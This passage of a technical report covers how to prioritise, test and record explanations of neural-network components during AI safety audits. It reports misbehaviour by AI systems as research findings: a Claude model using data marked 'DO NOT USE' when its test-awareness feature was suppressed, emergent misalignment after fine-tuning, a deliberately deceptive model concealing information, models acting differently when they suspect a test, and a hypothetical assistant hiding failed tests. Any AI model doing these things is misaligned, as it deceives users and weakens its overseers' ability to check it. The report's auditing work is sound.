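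Many teams don't measure the effect at all, and rank features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how badly this can go. Gemma 2 continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. A statistical method picked 39 features for this kind of task. Removing its top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40%. They chose this example for its contrast, but the pattern was general. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, gradient estimates correctly predicted whether removing a feature would help or hurt the right answer in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a regression on the feature's activity managed 17–35%. (They probably did worse than a coin toss because the regression read only the last token, so it predicted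 no change for features that were inactive there.)

Ranking components by how little is known about them, as the Unknome database does for proteins, directs attention to neglected ones. For autoencoder features, it would also put a lot of noise at the top, since the experts who used DECODE attributed most failed descriptions to features with no pattern. Measuring how much is known is more useful for excluding components that have already been explained.

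Researchers can also rank components by their effect in situations where a model could do harm. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a feature for "fake or suspicious content" that became more active over training on honeypots, which are prompts that tempt a model to misbehave. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model misbehaved more. In one test it trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE", while writing that this violated the policy. This feature already had a label, but the same comparison works for unlabelled components. The ranking covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to test. Normal variation in the feature's activity also predicted misbehaviour only weakly, so a large effect under intervention doesn't mean that a component explains much of what the model normally does.

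Researchers can also look for components that changed during fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had learned to give bad advice in one area and then misbehaved in others. Of 2.1 million features, the researchers kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature, by adding its direction to the model's activity, and selected the ten that caused the most misbehaviour. The nine features with the largest rises were not among the ten, and one of the ten ranked 573rd. Testing only the top 100 would have found four of them. Change in activity therefore helped shorten the list, but it ranked the features poorly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7–27% of features changed at all in the open models it examined.

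This criterion misses harmful components that existed before fine-tuning and didn't change. Its results can also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another group's experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on insecure code used an existing "persona" direction when the researchers trained only a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data.

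A good check on a method for comparing models is to run it on a model and an exact copy, which should produce no hits. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) passed this test. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare unrelated models and reserved some features for each. They found one in Alibaba's Qwen3 for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in Meta's Llama 3.1 for American exceptionalism. In a synthetic test with known answers, reserving features found more of the real differences but usually also more false ones. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. That is right if flagged features are quick to check, but when there are already too many to check, every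 false one delays work on a real one. They also suggest that interpretability scores could weed out flagged features that match no concept, but such a filter would also remove real features that nobody has explained yet.

Recurrence across training runs is supposed to separate real features from artefacts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on features from a model that predicts protein structures. A language model ran the intruder test on 141 features, and 17 passed. Of the 141, 17 recurred in autoencoders trained from other random starting points, and nine of those recurring features passed. Testing only the recurring features would have cut the number of tests per success from 8.3 to 1.9, but would have missed the other eight features that passed.

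The eight included some of the most interesting features. Five of the 17 features that passed respond to functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc, and only one of those five recurred. The recurring features mostly tracked a single amino acid wherever it appeared. A simpler rule keeps a feature if at least half of its strong activations fall on the same amino acid. It found 14 of the 17 successes, including four of the five functional-site features, and doesn't require training more autoencoders. But Jedryszek and Crook thought of this rule after looking at the results, and their judge mostly checked whether the amino acids matched, so the rule may just predict what this judge accepts.

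Ranking by cost alone would favour simple features like the amino-acid detectors, which are quick to explain and rarely surprising.

### Estimating what a study is worth

Cost belongs in the ranking, but only in proportion to what a team can expect in return. A simple rule is

$$\text{priority}=\frac{P(\text{explained})\times P(\text{decision changes}\mid\text{explained})\times\text{stakes}}{\text{cost}}$$

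The stakes are how much better the outcome is if the decision changes, measured on any scale the team uses consistently. The other criteria help estimate the terms. For example, recurrence is some evidence that a study will succeed, and an effect on honeypots makes it more likely that an explanation would change a decision.

Suppose a team has to decide whether to release a coding assistant, and must choose which of four unexplained components to study first. One is feature 41,977, from the invented table near the start of this report.

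| Component | Effect on ordinary text | Chance of explaining it | Chance that this changes the decision | Stakes | Days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 41,977, active on almost every token | 3.1% | 0.6 | 0.02 | 100 | 3 | 0.4 |
| An attention head with similar effects in earlier versions of the model | 1.2% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feature 5,150, which rose most during fine-tuning | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 2 | 1.5 |
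| Feature 63,002, active when the assistant's code fails a test | 0.0% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 5 | 1.8 |

Feature 63,002 comes first because explaining it might reveal that the assistant hides failed tests from its users, even though studying it takes longest and will probably fail. The component with the largest effect comes last because it probably does routine processing that is irrelevant to the release.

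The top two components could easily swap places. If the chance that explaining feature 5,150 changes the decision is 0.2 instead of 0.1, its priority doubles to 3.0, putting it first. If feature 63,002 takes ten days instead of five, its priority falls to 0.9, just above the attention head's 0.8. Doubling any one estimate for feature 41,977 would only bring it level with the attention head, and its priority would have to be more than 4.5 times as high to overtake feature 63,002. The team can therefore leave feature 41,977 for later, but it should treat the top two as tied, or work on each for an hour before committing several days to either.

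The hardest number to estimate is the chance that an explanation would change a decision, because nobody knows the explanation yet. A team that keeps records could use the share of past explanations of similar components that changed a decision. The rule also assigns no value to failed attempts, though these can change decisions too. A team that seriously tries and fails to explain feature 63,002 might reasonably restrict what the assistant is allowed to do.

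Leading interpretability teams increasingly choose work by its likely use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse engineering to work on specific safety problems. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team made a similar change over the past year and now prioritises work likely to affect safety immediately or within about 18 months. This makes sense while models are already misbehaving in ways that need investigation, but it favours problems that someone has noticed, so a component that nobody understands is less likely to be studied.

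### Letting early results choose the next experiments

Researchers can update the estimates as results come in. In adaptive screening, they test a small batch and use the results to choose the next one. Edwards and colleagues tried this on 20 CRISPR screens whose results were already known. In each of ten rounds, their system picked 100 genes and was then told which were hits. A language model chose the genes in the first three rounds from a description of the experiment, and a smaller model trained on 1,349 earlier screens chose them in the remaining seven.

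After testing about 5% of the genes, the system had found 27.7% of the hits, 5.67 times as many as random picking would find. The smaller model alone found 4.83 times as many as random picking, and the best language model alone found 4.81 times as many. Two methods that learned only from the current screen found about 2.5 times as many. In one screen, the smaller model found 11 hits in its fourth batch when given the results for the first 300 genes and 7 without them. Results could be less favourable in live experiments, because the researchers treated the old results as free of noise and assumed that every gene cost the same to test.

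In a neural network, gradients can estimate the effect of every single removal at once, so adaptive screening has little to add there. It would be more useful for expensive experiments, such as removing combinations of components, testing them in many situations or having an agent investigate each one. To build a system like this, researchers would need:

- **Many past screens of the same components.** Genes keep their identity from one experiment to the next, but features don't carry over to another model. One solution is to screen a single model on a thousand text collections and train the chooser on those results. To work on a new model, the chooser would have to describe components by properties such as their layer, how often they are active and what they affect.
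- **A reliable definition of a hit.** Scores for descriptions are a poor choice, because they can change almost completely when researchers draw different passages. The chooser would learn from noise.

The effects of combined changes are especially hard to predict. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) compared eight ways to predict the effect of altering two genes together when researchers had altered them only separately. The specialised neural networks didn't consistently beat adding the two separate effects, and the predictions furthest from this sum tended to be the least accurate. The actual interactions were large, so the models were missing real effects.

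Adding separate effects can't reveal redundancy, though. In the closing-bracket example, the sum for components A and B would wrongly predict no effect. Until predictors improve, researchers will have to test pairs directly, perhaps starting with components that are active on the same texts and feed the same later components.

### Choosing inputs that can reveal a role

A component can show an effect only on inputs that involve it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored 425,984 features in a small Gemma 2 model by comparing each prompt with an altered version. A feature could get a nonzero score only if its activity differed between the two versions, which was true of 10,700 to 31,100 features per example (3–7% of the total). The rest had to score zero, so their scores were not evidence that they were unimportant.

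The study of an unexplained feature naturally starts with text on which the feature is active, including text that activates it only moderately. The next step is to build pairs of texts that differ in one respect. To study feature 63,002, the team could take records of the assistant at work and change only whether the code passed its tests. It would then remove the feature from both versions and compare what the assistant tells the user. If removing the feature has the same effect in both, failed tests probably aren't what matters. The team would also need cases where the assistant has something to gain from hiding the failure, since a feature involved in hiding things might have no effect when the assistant loses nothing by being honest.

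For tasks that unfold over time, it also matters when features are measured. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies models that control robots, ranks features by how much they change at recurring events in a task. It compares this with ranking by average activity, which favours features that are always on.

Averaging over too much text can hide an effect completely. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately made deceptive for research. The features distinguished replies that concealed something from replies that confessed it, and did so again in independent releases of the data. But the difference disappeared when the analysis averaged the features' activity over the whole conversation instead of only the model's replies.

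### Discovering unknown concepts

All of this assumes that searching autoencoder features is worthwhile, which some researchers doubt after a series of disappointing results. Peng and colleagues reply that those results come from acting on known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are much better for discovering unknown ones. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it beforehand, even if it is familiar once pointed out.

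When researchers already know the concept, autoencoders have a poor record. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than ones that used the model's activity directly. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than amplifying a feature for making a model mention a given subject. Peng and colleagues think this is because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activity, and because language models are already good at following instructions.

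The results are better when researchers want to find the concept itself. To find out what makes people click on headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly. It also matters less here that features are unreliable, because once researchers have a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks", they can label every headline for protests and test the hypothesis without the feature.

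That check catches false discoveries but not missed concepts, because nothing prompts anyone to test a concept that no feature represents. An unknown concept in this sense is also very different from an unexplained component. The method produces a hypothesis by describing a feature, so a feature that nobody can describe produces none, however well it predicts clicks. Researchers looking for unexplained components would have to keep such features on the list.

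Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people think the most important problems involve known concepts. An audit that checks for one particular behaviour is an example. They also don't rule out that autoencoders will become competitive on such problems.

Other methods of discovery pose a stronger challenge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's next-token scores before and after fine-tuning, without looking inside the model, and lists the tokens whose scores changed most. This can reveal the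 purpose of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. The headline study is good evidence that features can generate useful leads, but it doesn't show that they are the best way to find surprises inside a model, because it compared them only with other ways of analysing text.

### Ranked and random selection

A ranked list, however good, can't reveal what the rest of the components are like. In the protein model, 53% of the recurring features passed the intruder test, compared with 12% of all 141. Someone who had studied only the recurring ones might have concluded that about half of all features are interpretable. (Even the 12% applies only to features that are active about as often as these, because Jedryszek and Crook chose that range after an earlier sample showed no benefit from recurrence.)

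A random sample supports estimates about the whole set, but it is a poor way to find rare components. If one component in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. It therefore makes sense to divide the budget. Suppose a team has 10,000 unexplained components and time for 200. It studies the 100 with the highest priority and a random 100 of the remaining 9,900, and finds that 40 of the first group and 2 of the second affect how the model behaves on honeypots. Each component in the random group stands for 99, so the estimated total is

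$$40+2\times 99=238$$

or 2.4% of the 10,000. Pooling the two groups would have given 42 out of 200, or 21%. The estimate is rough, since the random group could easily have contained no such components, or four.

The random group also tests the ranking. A success rate of 40% for ranked components against 2% for random ones would be strong evidence that the ranking works. If the rates were similar, the team could stop using it. The robot study includes features drawn at random from those that none of its rankings had selected.

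The team has to run the same tests on every component in the random group, including those that soon look uninteresting. Replacing them with more promising ones would bias the estimate, because the group, like the ranked list, would no longer be random.

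## Testing an explanation and recording what is unknown

After studying a component, a team usually wants to report that the component matters and what it does. These claims need separate tests. Removing feature 41,977 may damage the model even if every description of the feature is wrong. A description can also be correct when the feature only seemed important because of the texts used in the screen.

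### Confirming that a hit is real

The results of a screen depend partly on which texts happen to be chosen. Repeating the screen on the same texts confirms nothing, because the network gives the same output each time. Suppose a team screens 10,000 components that each have a true average effect of zero, and the choice of texts shifts each measured effect with a standard deviation of 0.1%. The largest measured effect will typically be almost 0.4%, which looks like a real hit but will probably fall back towards zero on fresh texts. Real hits tend to shrink a little too, because a component is more likely to top the list when chance has inflated its measured effect. The team should report the effect measured on the fresh texts.

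Testing the component on new texts of a different kind shows how widely it matters. For example, the name features that Munigety studied had much weaker effects on new kinds of prompt.

An effect that the ablation itself creates will recur on new texts, but a second kind of ablation can reveal it. If setting a component's output to zero does great damage and setting it to its average does almost none, the component may only supply a constant, as massive activations do. If both do similar damage, the network probably depends on the information the component carries.

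Removing anything of the same size might also do the same damage. The team can check this by removing random components from the same layer that are active about as often and about as strongly. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, used a similar control for amplifying features. They also added a random direction of the same length, and gave a feature credit only for what it achieved beyond that. If $b$ out of $B$ random controls do at least as much damage as the component, then

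$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

estimates how often an unremarkable component would do as much. With 99 controls, two of which do at least as much damage, $p$ is 0.03.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

A $p$ of 0.03 is fairly good evidence about a component that the team chose in advance, but poor evidence about one found through a large screen. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of an autoencoder with 32,000 features. If none of them had a real effect, about 1,600 would still have a $p$ below 0.05.

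The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported hits that are not real. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, $q$.
2. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank $k$ a limit of $kq/m$.
4. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit. Accept that component and every component ranked above it.

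Here is the procedure for ten invented components, with $q=0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | no | no |
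| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | no | no |

The team accepts four components. The third misses its own limit but is accepted because the fourth meets its limit. If none of the ten components had a real effect, about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them would have a p-value of 0.019 or less. Four did, so false hits should make up about 0.19/4, or just under 5%, of the accepted list. Accepting the top six, as a team that ignored the number of tests would have done, would raise this estimate to 0.41/6, or 7%.

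The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent, and for some kinds of positive dependence. Features often change together, so the p-values from a screen may not meet either condition. A stricter version of the procedure works for any kind of dependence, but here it would accept only the first component. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* instead uses knockoffs, a method that builds an artificial copy of each feature. The copies preserve the correlations between features but add no information about the outcome, so a feature counts only if it has a stronger relationship with the outcome than its copy does.

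The number of controls also limits what a screen can detect, since $p$ can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$. With 32,000 features, a lone real hit would need a $p$ of about 0.0000016, which takes about 640,000 controls. If 320 features are real hits, the threshold at rank 320 is 0.0005, and 1,999 controls are enough. A very low $p$ doesn't mean an effect is large, because with enough text almost any component will have some detectable effect. The team should therefore also set a minimum effect size in advance.

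### Four tests of an explanation

The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. A description can pass a stronger test and still fail a weaker one, so a team should run them all if it can.

| Test | What passing rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity on unseen text, including near misses | The description fits only the passages it came from, or confuses two similar things | The component has other triggers that the sample lacks |
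| Writing new inputs that activate the component | The description depends on some accident of the text collection | The network ignores the component |
| Predicting the effect of an intervention beforehand | The component only goes along with the behaviour | The component does something else on other inputs |
| Finding the same component after retraining or with another decomposition | The component is an arbitrary product of one training run | Every run has the same bias |

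The most informative inputs in the prediction test are near misses, which resemble inputs that fit the description but don't fit it themselves. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, an AI agent looking for a "cat" feature found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. The agent then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", which gave 44.00 and 24.54. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it. For a feature that supposedly detects Portuguese, good near misses are the same sentence in Spanish and an English sentence about Portuguese. The description should also predict better than a shuffled description and any simple rule that ignores descriptions, as Chen proposes.

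When a person or a model writes new inputs to test an explanation, only the first attempts should count. A writer who sees the activations and keeps revising will eventually find text that activates the feature, even if the explanation is wrong. Some inputs should also avoid the obvious words. For example, if a feature supposedly detects failed software tests, some inputs should describe a failure without using "failed" or "error".

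A prediction about an intervention should be specific enough that the result could show it to be wrong. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One hypothesis was that the first MLP layer marks which letters are "x". If so, replacing the layer's output at "c" with its normal output at an "x" should change the answers to 1, 1 and 2/3, exact values that few wrong explanations would predict.

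In another of Khan and colleagues' examples, an agent guessed that a component combined information from earlier words to detect spam. It planned to remove a neuron and see whether performance fell. Almost any explanation of an important component predicts this drop, so the result couldn't support the claim that the component used earlier words.

It also helps to write down in advance what each possible result would mean. Before removing the name features, Munigety listed three possible outcomes: the features are necessary, they contribute, or they only correlate with the answer. They turned out to contribute. Without the list, Munigety could easily have presented the same result as a success or as a failure.

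Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, propose an intervention that tests descriptions of several components at once. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers measured the effect of every swap and scored groups of heads with the same description on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is higher when swaps within a group change the predictions less than swaps between groups. Groups from published human analyses of five tasks scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The human groups therefore contain some information, but scores this close to zero mean that many heads with the same description are not interchangeable.

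### Does the feature come back after retraining?

An autoencoder starts from random weights set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, different runs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

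To decide which features two runs share, researchers need a rule for matching them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares the directions of features by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It counts a feature as shared if its similarity to a feature from the other run is above 0.7.

A feature with no close match in another autoencoder may still reflect something real. Suppose the network uses a three-dimensional space, and one autoencoder divides it along three perpendicular directions. Another autoencoder learns a direction halfway between all three. Its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt3\approx 0.58$, too low to count as a match, although both autoencoders found the same space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report such cases in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.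 Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred in every run. If a feature doesn't recur, the team should check whether the surrounding subspace does before calling the feature an artefact.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

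The paper cites evidence that several interpretability methods can give plausible results even on networks with random weights. In 2018, researchers found that maps of the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier could still look convincing after they had randomised the classifier's weights. Other groups trained probes that recovered information about language from random networks with surprising accuracy. The main evidence on autoencoders comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which compared Pythia language models of many sizes with versions of the same models that had random weights. In many settings, autoencoders trained on the two versions received similar automated interpretability scores.

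In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Versions with random feature directions or random activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of causal editing, the randomised versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

The salmon comparison is slightly unfair because a description of a feature in a random network can be true. Random layers scramble the token vectors but don't erase them, so a direction that is active on "pounds" may really exist. The mistake is treating that direction as something the network learned to compute.

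Méloux and colleagues' remedy is to rerun the whole method on randomised networks and compare the results. The p-value has the same formula as before, with $B$ randomised networks as the controls. Twenty networks can give a $p$ as low as 0.048, and 100 can give one as low as 0.0099.

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% by the last layer with random layers but rose slightly with trained ones, so the trained model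 had improved on the location information already in the names.

### Limits of the random-network test

A description can score higher than random networks and still be wrong. In the invented example about the word "pounds", the wrong description, *units of weight*, scored 0.77, so it would pass if features of random networks scored 0.5. A layer can also fail the test and still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues point out that BERT's other layers still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the token vectors.

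They also write that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if researchers randomise all the weights. This is too strong, because a test with a cut-off of 0.05 still lets through up to one artefact in twenty. The result also depends on what researchers randomise. Keeping the token vectors and scrambling the layers tests whether the layers add anything, but shuffling the labels doesn't test this.

The test is harder to apply to a single feature. A random network has no exact counterpart to feature 41,977, so the team has to compare that feature's score with the scores of similar features from autoencoders trained on random networks. Méloux and colleagues say the controls need not take much compute. This is true for probes, but 20 controls for an autoencoder would mean training 20 more autoencoders.

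Redundancy causes a problem that no random network can solve. Suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough to make the model close a bracket. The model works if researchers keep only A, only B, or both, so all three explanations fit perfectly. Méloux and colleagues analyse nearly the same case and prove that preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Researchers can instead switch A on in a text without a bracket. The model then responds as if there were one, which rules out the explanation that contains only B, because that explanation predicts no response. The same experiment with B rules out A alone. Until someone has run such experiments, the correct report is that either component is enough.

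In their view, exploratory work is exempt because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. A team can therefore publish a list of candidate components without random-network controls, as long as it doesn't present the labels as findings.

### How reliably AI agents run these tests

Testing thousands of components this way is realistic only if AI agents do most of it. Agents are good at finding features that respond to a concept, but much worse at finding ones that also control the output. Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts each and asked them to search the 131,072 features in a version of Gemma 2 for the best one for every concept. On a scale where 100 means a feature perfectly separates the concept from near misses and unrelated text, the best agent's features averaged 92.91 and reference features chosen by experts averaged 98.92. On how well they made the model write about the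 concept, the best agent's features scored 31.47 and the reference features scored 57.75.

Some agents designed a good test and then misread the result. Claude Opus 5, which had caught the false cat feature, chose a "Portuguese" feature even though its activation was higher on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible in its report.

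Khan and colleagues used 84 small networks built so that the researchers knew what each of 163 components did. Their system makes an agent observe a component, state a hypothesis and test it. The agents' hypotheses usually followed from their observations, but the tests often went wrong. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker.

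The same Claude model did less testing when it worked in Claude Code without a prescribed procedure. Of 31 cases, it ran a causal experiment in 15, relied on observation in 12, and guessed from the examples without loading the network in 4. It still identified the overall task as often as when it followed the procedure (77%), so a correct answer is weak evidence that an agent tested its explanation.

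Agents may also know the answer already. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads involved in the task with Mary and John, and their roles, without running an experiment. It never mentioned this prior knowledge during its analysis. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

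Published explanations can also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 passages and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

Agents are more useful as checkers if they can run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had agents review 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility. The reviewing agents found 67 of the 87 faults that human experts had found, and 51 others. Their agreement with the experts was above 80%, but it fell to about 45% when they couldn't run the code. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them reviewed each project, which makes the count of extra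 faults less certain.

Better models have since replaced the ones used in these studies, so code errors in particular should become rarer. Misread results and skipped experiments are harder to notice than code errors. It would be sensible to have a second agent rerun every experiment behind an important label, and to store the raw measurements with the agent's summary.

### Status labels for components

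An empty cell in the last column of a screen's table can mean either that nobody has looked or that people have looked and failed. Biologists distinguish these cases with a Gene Ontology code for searches that found nothing. The following labels are a new proposal for making the same distinction for network components.

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Not examined | There is no record that anyone has tried to explain the component |
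| Examined, nothing found | No description passed even the first of the four tests |
| Conflicting evidence | A description passed one test and failed another, or repeated runs disagreed |
| Suspected artefact | The effect appears with only one kind of ablation, or neither the feature nor the space around it came back after retraining |
| Explained, level 1 to 4 | A description passed every test up to that number and has failed none |

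A level 2 explanation covers only what activates the component, and level 3 adds its effect on the output. For neurons and attention heads, which don't depend on an autoencoder, level 4 would mean that the explanation also holds in another decomposition, such as one that divides up the weights.

Here is an invented entry for feature 41,977, which has been blank since the first table:

| Field | Entry |
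|---|---|
| Status | Examined, nothing found |
| Component | Feature 41,977, layer 12, with the exact versions of the model and the autoencoder |
| Method | Set to zero; repeated with the feature's average |
| Inputs | 2 million tokens of English web text; repeated on 2 million new tokens |
| Effect | Prediction error rose by 3.1%, and by 2.9% on the new text; 2.4% with the average |
| Controls | None of 9,999 random directions of the same size did as much damage ($p$ = 0.0001) |
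| Denominator | 118,400 features tested, 640 accepted as hits, 95 of them without a passing description |
| Thresholds | False discovery rate 5%, which put the limit for $p$ at 0.00027; pass mark 0.70 for descriptions |
| Descriptions tried | 14, from three language models and one person; best score 0.22 (shuffled descriptions 0.03) |
| Also tried | Position in the text and the model's confidence; best correlation 0.34 |
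| Not tried | Computer code, other languages, retrained autoencoders, removal together with other features |
| Date and effort | 4 December 2026; three working days |
| Look again when | The model's weights change, or a new describer succeeds on similar features |

The entry is useful even though the feature is still unexplained. Replacing the feature's activation with its average does nearly as much damage as setting it to zero, so the feature probably doesn't just supply a constant. The 95 unexplained hits are 15% of all hits and 0.08% of the features tested. The next team can start with the items under "not tried".

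### What public databases record

Neuronpedia, a public website of features, keeps part of this information. For some features it stores the description, the passages, the scoring model and its output for each passage. It doesn't store which tokens were marked in the fuzzing tests, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. Chen found only one autoencoder with scoring runs for a large number of features. Among the first 1,200 features at one layer of Gemma 2, 12 had a stored run. A reader can't tell whether anyone has tested the other 1,188 descriptions elsewhere and got a poor result.

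Adding a status, a denominator and a date to such a database would be a fairly small change. Persuading people to submit failures is harder, because publishing a "nothing found" result brings little credit and may look like poor work.

### Is an honest "unknown" worth maintaining?

One could reasonably object that keeping such a record takes too much work. A model can have millions of features, and developers replace models within months. Old failures also become less informative each time the tools improve, so a database full of outdated unknowns might be worse than an empty one.

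Most features would need no work, because "not examined" can be the default. In the example, 640 hits need full entries, and software can fill in the method, inputs, thresholds and date when it runs the screen. People or agents only need to add what they tried and what they left out. If that takes ten minutes for each of the 95 unexplained features, the total is about 16 hours. Preventing one other team from repeating the three-day study of feature 41,977 would save more time than that.

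Keeping the entries up to date takes the most work. A team can limit this work by re-examining a component only when one of the listed conditions applies, and by leaving the original dates on old entries. Unlike an undated blank, an entry from 2024 that lists its methods is still useful to a reader who knows that better methods now exist.

The objection is stronger for models that will soon be retired, because few of their entries will carry over to a new model. For these models, full records make sense only for components that could affect a decision about the model.

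## What an audit can conclude when parts remain unexplained

An audit is an investigation of whether a model has harmful behaviours or aims, reported to someone who must act on the answer. Suppose the team with the coding assistant has screened its components, explained most of the important ones and found nothing harmful. It would like to report that nothing harmful is there. That follows only if four things are true:

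1. The tools cover all the computation that matters.
2. The explanations are right.
3. The inputs include those on which the harm would show.
4. No harmful mechanism is spread over components that each fall below the screen's thresholds.

If any of these four is false, the assistant may still be harmless, but the audit hasn't shown that it is. If the doubts are independent, a team that is 90% sure of each should be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

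### Coverage and correct explanations

Even a good completeness score applies to only one prompt, so coverage is easy to doubt. Error nodes blocked the investigation of the scrambled malware request, which is the kind of disguised request an auditor wants to understand.

An audit only has to cover the computation behind the harm in question, and a team can partly test whether it does. Suppose an assistant admits its failed tests in 98% of trial runs. The team removes every part of the model it can't explain and repeats the runs. If the rate stays at 98%, the explained parts are enough to produce the honest reports in those runs, though the unexplained parts could still matter in other situations. If the rate falls, the result is hard to interpret, because removing so much may have broken the model.

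Many wrong explanations pass the usual tests. But a harmful mechanism probably involves several components, and the auditor would have to mislabel all of them to miss it. If 10% of labels are wrong and the mechanism has three components, the chance that all three labels are wrong is one in a thousand.

That figure optimistically assumes independent errors. Automated describers all tend to focus on the words that activate a component, and they can miss what the component is for. Agreement among three similar describers is therefore weaker evidence than one description that also predicts the result of an intervention.

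### Triggers and thresholds

A model may cause harm only when given a trigger that nobody tries. It may also behave well because its input looks like a test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed its feature for suspicious content.

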